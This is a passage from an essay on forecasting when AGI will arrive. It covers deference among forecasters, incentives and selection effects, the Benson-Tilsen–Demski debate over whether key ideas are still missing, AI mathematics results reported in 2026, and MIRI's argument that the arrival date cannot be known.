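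Even these names are not all separate sources. Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report together because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. One commenter suspected that some of the less popular sources also deferred to the popular ones. Respondents may have overstated their independence, since it is flattering to say you worked out your own view. The survey did not define how much thought an opinion needed to count as someone's own, and its volunteers may not have been typical even of the two forums.

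In 2022, deferring to Cotra, the most popular source, did not produce a short timeline. Her median was then 18 years away, and her earlier report gave a date that now looks too late. People who defer to a source copy its errors, which can make their estimates too early or too late.

Independent opinions are valuable because their errors partly cancel out. If ten people make separate estimates with unrelated errors of similar size, the typical error of the average is about a third of the typical error of one estimate. If nine of them copy the tenth, the average is simply the tenth person's estimate, with all of its error. Most cases fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the number of independent opinions that n people are worth is:

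effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For ten people, this gives ten when ρ is 0 and one when ρ is 1. When ρ is 0.5, ten opinions are worth fewer than two independent ones, and when ρ is 0.9, about 1.1.

Mistaking copies for independent opinions can greatly change a conclusion. The outsider in the earlier example was right to raise the chance of transformative AI within ten years from 20 to 27 per cent after hearing one person's view, because an early date seemed one and a half times as likely if AI was near as if it was not. Hearing the same view from ten people who had each reached it independently would raise the chance to about 94 per cent. If nine of them had copied the tenth, it should stay at 27 per cent.

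Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has warned several times about information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others seem to hold it, and so help persuade the next person. His *Dangers of deference* (September 2022) says that a group whose members defer a lot will count the same evidence two, three or four times. The problem gets worse when people defer to whoever already has the most followers. People who take a date from someone else also lack the reasoning behind it, so they cannot tell which new evidence should change it. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he is reluctant to give probabilities, partly because he thinks doing so feeds cascades.

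Benson-Tilsen's *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) calls the apparent consensus that AGI will arrive within a decade somewhat overconfident and "somewhat unreal". He accepts that everyone has to defer to others on most questions, but he wants people to say when they are doing it. If someone says they expect AGI soon because a particular person does, critics can examine that person's argument instead of arguing with a vague consensus. In 2016, for example, he justified his own research on decision theory with a long argument about AI, and he now wishes he had said that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was. Benson-Tilsen also has a position to defend, since he expects AGI to take a long time because he thinks important ideas are still missing.

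Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, said in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Benson-Tilsen, that for several years his views had depended heavily on whoever he had talked to most recently, although his timeline had become shorter on average. His median for superintelligence was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen or Sam Eisenstat, but less than ten years away after he talked to Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau.

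Demski later settled on a shorter timeline and gave two reasons. OpenAI's release of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, suggested to him that companies could change their methods when the old ones stopped producing gains. *AI 2027* convinced him that AI only needed to keep improving at the skills that speed up AI research, because its other abilities could catch up afterwards. Others can evaluate these arguments, so his new view is more than simple deference. However, the second came from a scenario whose lead author was Kokotajlo, who had already been shortening Demski's timeline in conversation.

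A commenter on Clarke's 2022 post pointed out that people may believe technical arguments persuaded them when they are really trusting the speaker. The arguments they hear are also a biased selection, because people tend to repeat the ones that support their own conclusion.

A borrowed belief may still be correct. Another commenter on the post remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to reach a particular milestone. Their reason was that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter talked to a couple of these trusted people, who said the same thing and had also heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Their agreement added almost nothing to Hassabis's opinion, but he was right, and AI reached the milestone about a year later.

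### Money, attention and reputation

Leaders of AI companies have reasons to predict AGI soon. An early date makes a company look more valuable to investors and helps it recruit researchers who want to be where the important work is happening. 80,000 Hours says these leaders' forecasts are easy to dismiss, because the people who run such companies tend to be those already optimistic about AI, and they want to promote their work and raise money. It still gives the forecasts some weight because the leaders know the most about the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though somewhat too optimistic. It expects progress to be slower than they predict, but perhaps by only a few years.

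Safety advocates gain attention from early dates, because a danger that might arrive in three years is a stronger reason to donate, change careers or pass a law than one that might arrive in 40. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), a LessWrong post by a long-standing member of that community, says that people around the forum have spent about two decades trying to frighten others into action, and that this has led to burnout, a belief that the ends justify the means, and deceit about what some projects were for. The post still describes AI as a real danger, and suggests reconsidering the strategy if the world looks much the same in 2028.

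The early dates that attract the most attention may not represent what most safety researchers believe. One commenter said that people with reasonably short timelines mostly considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, and that *AI 2027* was unusually aggressive. Some researchers also focus on early arrival because it would leave the least time to prepare. This can be sensible even if they think a later date is more likely, but outsiders may wrongly assume that they expect the early one.

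Many academics have incentives to be cautious. AI has been through several "winters", periods when promises failed and funding dried up, and researchers who remember them have reason to protect the field's reputation. A professor who predicts AGI within five years also risks looking foolish soon, a risk that is smaller with a 50-year prediction because the professor will probably have retired before anyone can check it. In late 2018, *Thoughts on short timelines* reported that most machine-learning researchers its author had met confidently dismissed the possibility of AGI within ten years, often without seriously discussing it.

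Academics can also benefit from exaggeration. In 1982, Japan began its Fifth Generation project, an expensive attempt to build machines that could reason. Ten years later, as the project was winding down, some American computer scientists admitted privately that colleagues had overstated the threat from Japan to get more government money for their own research.

One can easily find a motive for any forecast. A company might predict early success to attract investors, or try to avoid regulation by playing down what its systems will soon be able to do. A safety researcher might exaggerate the danger to gain status, although someone who mainly wanted money or status could find much easier careers. Nobody has measured how strong these incentives are, so they justify checking each group's arguments but not moving its dates by a particular number of years.

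### What the bias leaves open

Selection makes a bias likely, but it does not show that a date is wrong. In the invented example, transformative AI could arrive in 11 years, in 30 or in 80. The sorting makes both the insiders' and the outsiders' averages unreliable, so we would still have to examine the evidence about AI to find out which group is closer.

Correcting for selection can also go too far. *Thoughts on short timelines* observed that people who expect AGI soon are much more likely to spend years thinking about it, and that little outside evidence confirmed the expertise of people in effective altruism. The essay put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 1 or 2 per cent, largely because there was also no sign of sufficiently fast progress. In 2023, the much broader group in Grace's survey gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027.

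Some people will always believe in short timelines, just as some believed earlier hype about AI, and a few stubborn professors will deny that AGI is near until it arrives. So the essay usefully suggested comparing the number of believers with the numbers we would expect if short timelines were right and if they were wrong. The author thought there were fewer believers than we would expect if short timelines were right and, though this was unclear, somewhat more than we would expect if they were wrong.

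People who change their minds after joining the field are evidence against a pure selection effect, because selection depends on what they believed beforehand. But they may have adopted their colleagues' views. When Cotra moved her date earlier in 2022, she attributed the change largely to further thought and conversations with other people, which could mean either learning or deference. Ryan Greenblatt lengthened his timeline in 2025, which is better evidence of a response to events because selection would favour early dates, though several forecasters he talks to lengthened theirs at around the same time.

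Estimates have also shortened among people who did not choose to work on AGI. 80,000 Hours found that every group it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Toner (2025) reports that company leaders and traditional sceptics now mostly expect advanced AI in three to 20 years. Selection into AGI research cannot explain why the sceptics moved. If AGI researchers knew something in 2015 that others did not, as Grace's expertise explanation suggests, we would expect other people to move towards their dates later, and many have. But everyone saw the same impressive products after 2022, so the shift could also be a shared reaction to new evidence or to hype.

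### Data that could separate selection from knowledge

The most useful data would be forecasts from the same people before and after they enter the field. Researchers could ask several thousand computer science students when they expect AGI, then ask again a few years later, when some have begun working on AGI or AI safety. Any gap between future entrants and their classmates in the first survey would be due to selection, because the entrants would not yet have learned anything from the field. If the gap later widened, the cause would probably be what the entrants had learned or heard there. Both groups would see the same news, so comparing them would remove most of its effect.

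Suppose, with invented numbers, that students who later enter the field first give a median estimate of 2045, while their classmates give 2060. Three years later, the medians are 2038 and 2058. The gap has grown from 15 years to 20, so about 15 years come from selection and five from working in the field. Researchers would also have to follow people who leave. If those who expect a late date tend to quit, the average estimate among those who remain will get earlier even if nobody changes their mind.

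This would not show whether the extra five years came from knowledge or deference. One way to find out would be to ask the same people for predictions that can be checked within a year. If they have learned something about AI, these predictions should become more accurate than their classmates', but merely adopting someone else's date for AGI would not improve them.

An experiment could measure deference directly. A commenter on Clarke's post proposed asking people for the probability of some claim about AI, showing them an estimate from an expert in the subject, an expert in something else, or a layperson, and then asking again. The commenter suggested comparing the answers with a simple rule, in which people who start with no evidence about the claim multiply their own odds by the other person's. Someone who began at 20 per cent and saw an estimate of 60 per cent would move to 27 per cent.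 If people moved much further when the estimate came from a famous forecaster, that would show how much weight they gave to reputation.

The Forecasting Research Institute already runs part of such a study. Its panel answers questions every month, so the answers could show which members change their dates first after a new development and which follow. But the experts were already established in their fields when the panel began, and the panel has no record of what they expected before they entered those fields.

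## The view that general intelligence still needs ideas nobody has

Studying machine minds does not always lead people to expect AGI soon. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has spent years thinking about what a dangerous general mind would require, and in 2025 he put the chance that the leading companies' methods would produce AGI by 2030 at less than 4 per cent. Several prominent AI researchers also think current systems lack something important, as apparently did the 76 per cent in the AAAI survey who doubted that scaling would be enough. These people disagree about what is missing, and some expect AGI soon anyway.

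### Benson-Tilsen's argument

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (July 2023), Benson-Tilsen uses "AGI" to mean a system that has very large effects on the world in the way humanity does, by figuring out how to figure things out and then using what it learns to make powerful tools. A program could pass every professional exam and still fall well short of this definition.

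He starts by claiming that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, meaning ideas about how to learn and think that someone could build into a program. A computer doesn't contain them by default, just as a pile of steel isn't already a bridge. He sees no strong evidence that researchers already have most of them. He concludes that we should be very unsure about the date, although recent progress makes early dates somewhat more likely. Someone that unsure should spread their probability over many decades, which makes their timeline long.

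The obvious objection is that today's AI systems can do so much that they are strong evidence against this view. Benson-Tilsen replies that when an AI did something that seemed to need general intelligence, people rightly concluded that the AI was more general than they had expected. He thinks they should also have concluded that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought. He compares this to the invention of search engines, which suddenly let anyone bring up a fine poem by typing a few words. Nobody concluded that computers had become poets, because everyone knew that a person had written the poem.

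Benson-Tilsen thinks the main thing missing is the ability to form ideas "originarily", by working them out instead of copying them. A child develops the concept of a chair largely from experience and later learns the word for it. The child has to form the concept even though other people already have it. A language model picks up the concept from what people have written. He gave three signs that current systems lack this ability: they did badly on truly new tasks, they needed far more data than people do, and a person who knew everything they knew could do much more with it.

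He also doubts that current training will supply the ability. People usually publish their conclusions and leave out the false starts and half-formed ideas that led to them, so text contains little about how they were reached. AI companies also mostly reward performance on single tasks that are quick to run and easy to score, whereas evolution could select for a change in the brain that helped only after 20 years of learning. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects the companies' systems to be strong on such tasks and much weaker elsewhere.

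He gives the same answer to people who see no remaining obstacles. Before predicting that engineers will finish the world's first bridge within a few years, you would want to know what a bridge needs and to have seen its main parts work. People who have no design for a general mind may see no obstacles because they don't know what the design involves.

That is a good reason to distrust a confident early date, but it doesn't establish a late one. If nobody knows how many ideas are missing, the number could be one. Spreading the probability of AGI evenly over the 50 years from mid-2025 gives about an 11 per cent chance by the end of 2030, well above Benson-Tilsen's figure. To get below 4 per cent, he also has to assume that the missing ideas are hard to find. He believes this, and it became a main point in his debate with Abram Demski.

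### The debate with Abram Demski

When the debate began in 2025, Demski thought it at least as likely as not that AI would be rapidly improving itself by about 2030. He first noted that GPT-1 wrote roughly like a primary school pupil in 2018, GPT-3 like a high school student in 2020, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. He argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at around human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that these systems learn from human writing, so one might expect them to stop there. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

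He then argued that companies had already found ways past that limit. A model that only imitates text can't do much better than the people who wrote it. Training on human ratings, which companies used for ChatGPT, raises the limit to the best answers people can recognise. Reasoning models practise on problems a computer can mark, so they can in principle go beyond what people can judge. A system that drew every conclusion that follows from existing knowledge would beat human experts at answering questions in their own fields, even without forming new concepts.

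Two experiments made Demski doubt that the weaknesses were fundamental. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers trained models to about the level of GPT-2 on roughly as much language as a person encounters. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that GPT-2 is far worse than current models. Demski replied that the budgets were small, and that he had once thought even this result impossible. In the other, a model that had seen only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the function's code. Demski saw this as a small sign of creativity, but Benson-Tilsen thought the model had merely attached a label to something it already had.

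Demski worried that this kind of reply could go on forever, with "creativity" coming to mean whatever AI can't do yet. An audience member at an earlier live discussion had the opposite worry, that Demski could suggest a fix for every known weakness and still miss the ones nobody had noticed. Demski replied that AI developers can discover weaknesses one at a time, because they can try again after each failure.

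His other argument, taken from *AI 2027*, was that AI could speed up AI research without much creativity. A professor's vision of how a mind works might take several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If AI reduced that to a few weeks, researchers could try every promising idea in the existing literature. Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI could speed up the relevant research, but doubted it would more than double the pace. He argued that most people never have an idea of the necessary depth, so giving them ten times as much spare time wouldn't produce ten times as many such ideas. He also thought the companies were mostly working on something else, so speeding up their research wouldn't help.

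By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30 per cent. Companies had made a major change to their training methods about once every two years, so he expected only one or two more before AI became a significant help to researchers. He thought AI would take off before 2030 only if those changes were enough, or if companies got there by using more computing power before the money ran out in about 2028. If only computing power changed by July 2030, he put the chance of superintelligence at no more than 10 per cent.

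Benson-Tilsen named three things that he thought language models probably would not do in the next few years:

- come up on their own with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those of human colleagues
- do insightful science on their own
- match the models of the time after training on 300 times less data

He later said that 1,000 or 3,000 times less would have been closer to what he meant. He rejected benchmarks as a test because they usually consist of short tasks with clear answers and a familiar form. If nothing dramatic had happened by the time growth in computing power slowed, around 2030, Demski would count this as evidence against his own view and against deep learning, the method behind all current leading systems.

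### What other researchers think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks AI needs to understand the physical world. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he regards large language models as a dead end and left Meta to build "world models", which predict what will happen in an environment and what effect an action will have. In November 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he supported this with a calculation. A typical language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, each roughly a word and taking three bytes to store, which comes to somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second:

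16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun concludes that text alone can never produce human-level AI. His calculation does show that text is only a small part of what people learn from, but bytes are a poor measure of useful information, since one moment of vision looks much like the next. Children born blind also grow up to be generally intelligent. And the argument fits poorly with Benson-Tilsen's view that AI is missing a way to learn from little data, because by LeCun's figures a child has had as much data as a language model, only of a different kind.

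Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that language models learn by imitating what people say rather than from the consequences of their own actions. He wants systems that have goals in the world and keep learning for as long as they run. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, so a system that has practised every known task might still have little intelligence. In 2025, however, he shortened his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five, because reasoning models had begun to adapt to unfamiliar problems.

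Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, has said that it may need one or two more breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning and long-term planning. Even so, the Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he thought AGI was two to three years away and that he was "updating nearer and nearer".

Ege Erdil argues for a longer wait because AI still has to acquire many abilities that most jobs require, such as keeping track of a situation for months, coping with missing information and acting sensibly when plans change. Benchmarks barely measure these abilities, so he thinks AI's gains on benchmarks exaggerate its usefulness. In his view, each ability may take years of investment. More computing power may eventually provide them, so Erdil could be right about the wait even if AI doesn't need the new ideas that Benson-Tilsen says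 it does.

### How the number of ideas affects the date

Hassabis and Benson-Tilsen both think breakthroughs are missing, yet their timelines could hardly be more different. A simple model shows how this is possible. Suppose AGI needs k more ideas, which arrive at random at an average rate of r a year. The median wait is then approximately:

median wait ≈ (k − ⅓) ÷ r

| Ideas still needed | Median wait at one idea every two years | Median wait at one idea every ten years |
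|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 years | 7 years |
| 2 | 3.4 years | 17 years |
| 5 | 9.3 years | 47 years |

If two ideas are missing and they arrive at Demski's rate of one every two years, the median would be close to Hassabis's estimate. Five ideas at one every ten years would take about half a century. Demski counted the training behind ChatGPT and the later reasoning models as two recent breakthroughs. Benson-Tilsen wouldn't count either as the kind of idea he means, so they disagree about both how quickly such ideas come and how many are left.

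The model also assumes that the missing ideas are found at a constant rate. If AI systems can have deep ideas themselves, that rate could rise sharply, and even a long list might not take long to complete. AI achievements in mathematics and computer science are therefore relevant to when transformative AI will arrive, even when employers have no use for the results.

### Results in 2026

AI scores on Chollet's tests have risen quickly. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan its actions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results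 quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

Astra's scores show that current methods can produce systems that learn an unfamiliar game by exploring it. But the 30-point gap between its two scores suggests that its performance still depends heavily on the setup people give it. Benson-Tilsen had already rejected benchmarks of this kind as a test of his view, so the result counts less against him than against sceptics who had treated ARC-AGI as the measure of what AI lacked.

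Mathematics is a more direct test of his view, since he had named mathematical concepts as something to watch. During the 2025 debate, he and Demski agreed that language models handled textbook mathematics well but made basic mistakes on unfamiliar questions. Their assessment was out of date within months. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a February 2026 challenge called First Proof, which gave entrants a week to have AI solve ten research questions that mathematicians had chosen as unlikely to be in any training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

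In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. On 1 August, OpenAI released solutions to ten more problems. Willison (2026) notes that nobody had made progress on the main result for any of the ten in at least a decade. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, but did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

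At that point it was still possible to argue that AI was only extending human ideas. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) divided the results into counterexamples to claims that people had been trying to prove, and new uses of known techniques. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, agreed that the systems were not yet better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics. He reasoned that if they were, their speed would produce "much more of a flood of results". But he pointed out that they could also prove difficult statements.

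Many results followed two months later. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about a function that governs how often prime numbers occur. They wrote the proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day.

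Three days later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. Computer scientists had known since the 1990s how to find such a tree in time proportional to the size of the network using random choices. For decades they had looked for an equally fast method without randomness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that the three researchers described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI". The researchers verified, simplified and explained those ideas.

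### Whether these results contain new ideas

The spanning-tree algorithm is the hardest of these results to reconcile with Benson-Tilsen's view. He warned against treating all research as one kind of activity, and gave inventing and implementing a "genuinely novel algorithm" as an example of something quite different from routine programming. An AI has now invented such an algorithm, which also comes close to contradicting his prediction that language models would not do insightful science on their own, although people chose the problem and recognised the value of the answer.

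The Riemann proof is more famous, but we know less about the thinking in it. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said researchers were "pretty sure" that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unlinked areas. If he was right, the proof contains a very deep idea, but nobody has found it yet. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true." According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the outline that Alpöge published makes no sense to experts in the field, and the work seems to have needed his expertise in a way that other recent AI results did not.

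Mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, comparing it with Claude's could show whether Claude found an idea of its own or reached the result through a longer combination of familiar ones. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a text that gives people no understanding shouldn't count as a proof. Their argument is about what mathematics is for. A proof could be full of new ideas that people haven't yet understood, so its obscurity is little evidence of how creative the system was.

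Benson-Tilsen can reply consistently with what he said about earlier, much smaller results. Asked whether AI solutions to some open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős had changed his mind, he answered "very little / hard to evaluate". He said he would expect large gains wherever a system can make progress through many algebra-like steps, and that such gains would be little evidence of general intelligence. He would consider new mathematical concepts much stronger evidence. He now thinks it plausible that AI will form some limited new concepts, though he would still be surprised if it formed many that were as useful as the ones people produce.

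He had put concepts at the top of his list of predictions before the results came in, so this distinction is not just an after-the-fact excuse. The former mathematician David Bessis draws a similar line in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He describes one of his best theorems as shockingly easy to prove once the preliminary definitions are right, so a count of theorems can miss much of the creative work. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI making the same concession about his own company's model: "Astra isn’t building new branches of mathematics".

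Still, the view has become harder to defend. If every success shows only that the task needed less intelligence than people thought, no list of solved problems could count against the view, as Demski feared. The range of tasks that supposedly needed the missing ideas has also shrunk a great deal since 2025. Even if Benson-Tilsen is right about concepts, AI that invents algorithms without them might do much of the work of improving AI.

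Some sceptics have changed their minds. Daniel Litt, a mathematician known for resisting hype, observed in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that models had not really solved problems requiring creativity. In March 2025 he gave three-to-one odds against AI writing papers as good as that year's best, at a similar cost to human experts, by 2030. By February 2026 he expected to lose that bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal agents, had argued in comments on the Demski debate that language models were hopeless at acting in the world, but said success on realistic software tasks of eight to 16 hours would change his mind. He lost a bet on the question because of Claude Opus 4.6, and now thinks very short timelines are more likely than not. He added that he had still seen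 no very convincing original insights from language models, though he wrote this before the autumn's results.

LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most of the real world is much harder to predict (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, whereas no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

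### Long and messy work

A computer can check a mathematical proof as easily as it can test the programs that Ryan Greenblatt's agents wrote, but most work is much harder to check. In April 2026, Redwood Research published Greenblatt's prediction that by the end of the year AI would complete half of all reasonably difficult programming tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. He expected AI to reach 90 per cent success only on tasks that take people closer to hours or days. An employer who can't easily tell good work from bad needs that higher success rate.

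Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, considers the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers have tried to measure it by having AI agents run simulated vending machines, organise live events and manage a real café and shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin finds that models still struggle with such tasks. A café manager gets no score after each decision, and a mistake with a supplier may not show for weeks.

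Even within research, progress has not sped up everywhere. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared the rates of public discovery in several fields. Researchers were finding security flaws much faster and mathematical results somewhat faster, but optimisations, such as more efficient ways to do a known calculation, had not accelerated dramatically. The review came before OpenAI's October release and the spanning-tree algorithm, and it could not include discoveries that companies had kept private.

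These gaps fit Erdil's view better than Benson-Tilsen's. An AI that can invent an algorithm but can't reliably run a café may lack practice, memory or a way to learn on the job, rather than creativity. Companies could perhaps supply these with existing methods, by training on longer, more realistic tasks, but such tasks are slow to run and hard to score. The results so far are also consistent with Hassabis's belief that one or two breakthroughs are still needed.

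### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Benson-Tilsen has said he would think AGI was substantially closer if an AI produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, at about the same rate, in a field that needs them. Mathematics may soon show whether AI can do this. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, according to Quanta Magazine. If AI can form good concepts, then mathematicians should soon be adopting definitions that came from it and building further theory on them. Researchers could count these definitions and compare the total with the number that come from people. Gowers has suggested that a related sign would be AI proving theorems by methods that surprise mathematicians at first and later seem natural.

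Another test is to remove an idea from the training data and see whether an AI can rediscover it. Hassabis has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and asking it to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Benson-Tilsen once suggested doing the same with angular momentum, then decided that the test was too vague, because important concepts develop gradually and leave traces in many related ideas. Hassabis's version has this problem too. Einstein had already published some of the key physical reasoning by 1911, and the necessary geometry was decades old. A model that succeeded would have assembled the theory from existing parts, as Einstein did to a large extent.

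The amount of data a model needs is easier to measure. Benson-Tilsen doubted that a model could match the leading systems of the time if it were trained on only ten times as much text as a well-read person reads by age 40. If that person has read 5,000 books of 100,000 words each, the limit would be five billion words, about 4,000 times less than the 20 trillion tokens in LeCun's example. Success would show that researchers had found a way for models to learn from text about as efficiently as people do. The model would have to learn without help from a larger model, because it could otherwise copy what the larger one had learned from far more data.

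To test Erdil's argument, researchers would need to choose projects at random from ordinary jobs instead of selecting those that are easy to score. An AI would work on each project alongside people for several months, with incomplete instructions and changing goals, and experienced managers would compare its results with those of human employees. If AI did as well as people across most occupations, the gap between benchmarks and real work would have closed. If it kept solving famous math problems but failed at most of these projects, the case for a longer wait would be much stronger.

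## The view that the arrival date cannot be known

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Demis Hassabis disagree about how many ideas AI still needs. Others think nobody can settle that question early enough for the answer to be useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect AI far more capable than people, probably before long, but they say nobody can know when it will arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, takes the same position.

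### Easy calls and hard calls

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it can be easy to predict that a technology is possible and will matter, but hard to predict exactly when somebody will get it working, even for the person who understands it best. Szilard was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions correctly, but in 1939, six years before the first atomic bomb, it was still hard for him to predict when one would be built.

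MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* adds two more cases. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Forecasts of fusion power have erred in the other direction, as people have been calling it "twenty years away" for the past fifty years.

These cases show that well-informed people can misjudge a date badly, but not how often they do. People repeat Wilbur's remark because it turned out so wrong, and they are less likely to retell an accurate forecast. Even the remark is uncertain, because in the book's supplement he says a thousand years instead of fifty. People have also predicted some difficult dates correctly. In 1961, President Kennedy set the goal of landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA did so in July 1969. NASA's engineers already had working rockets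 and knew most of what they had to build, advantages the Wrights lacked in 1901. A fair test would collect dated forecasts for many technologies, all made before anyone knew the outcome, and measure their errors.

Whether a technology is feasible can also be hard to judge. Yudkowsky has pointed out that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later, Fermi ran the first reactor. Szilard had found the question easy, but Fermi, one of the best physicists alive, got it wrong. The claim that superhuman AI is coming therefore needs its own argument, because the history of nuclear weapons cannot establish it.

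### Why the date might stay hidden

Twenty years ago, sceptics could list things AI couldn't do, such as recognising images, translating, writing programs and playing Go. AI now does all of them, and MIRI says the remaining gap between AI and superintelligence consists "mostly of intangibles". If nobody can measure what is missing, AI's success at another task gives little idea of how much remains.

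However, some intangibles are becoming measurable. Research taste was Ryan Greenblatt's main example of a skill that standard tests miss. Lifland and colleagues report that in August 2026 Brendan Halstead mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. The test covered only tasks whose results can be verified, so it may have missed the hardest part of the skill.

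MIRI also expects threshold effects, in which a small improvement has a very large result. Chimpanzees and humans have broadly similar brains and only a few million years of separate evolution, but only humans built cities and reactors. For AI, the threshold that worries MIRI most is the point at which automated research feeds on itself. Suppose each improvement to AI speeds up research enough to bring about r further improvements. One improvement then leads, in total, to:

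1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose each improvement in AI leads to r further improvements on average. The total, counting the first, is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. Once r reaches 1, the total has no limit. The same arithmetic applies to a nuclear chain reaction, where r is the number of further fissions that each fission causes. A forecaster who doesn't know r, or how fast it is rising, can't say when it will reach 1.

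Thresholds can still be predictable in principle. As Fermi's team stacked the layers of their reactor in 1942, they measured the neutrons and calculated in advance which layer would start the reaction. For AI, the closest equivalent to those measurements is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up AI research, and such estimates are still rough.

The number of innovations still to come is also unknown. Yudkowsky's best guess is that between zero and two of them will be as significant as the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. MIRI notes that some problems are solved surprisingly early, as Go was by the program AlphaGo, and others surprisingly late, like the rare failures that held up self-driving cars. It sees no formal method for calculating the year of arrival. It considers estimates of how much computing power amounts to human-level intelligence almost pure speculation, and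 thinks that drawing them on the same graph as measured trends makes them look more solid than they are.

Even so, MIRI says it would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, but would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. If "surprised" means MIRI gave the outcome less than a 10 per cent chance, it gives superintelligence at least a 90 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years, which is a much bolder claim than "nobody knows". The researchers in Grace's 2023 survey collectively gave even HLMI, a lower bar, only a 50 per cent chance within 24 years.

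The upper limit also fits awkwardly with an unknown number of missing ideas. If AI needs two more, and they arrive at random once a decade on average, the chance of waiting more than twenty years is about 41 per cent. It drops to 9 per cent if they arrive every five years on average. MIRI expects a faster rate because tens of thousands of researchers with tens of billions of dollars would look for other methods if the current ones stopped working. That argument is sensible, but it is also a forecast about timing.

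### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that if the date will stay unclear, waiting for a clear sign is a mistake. The essay starts from a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 per cent of the time.

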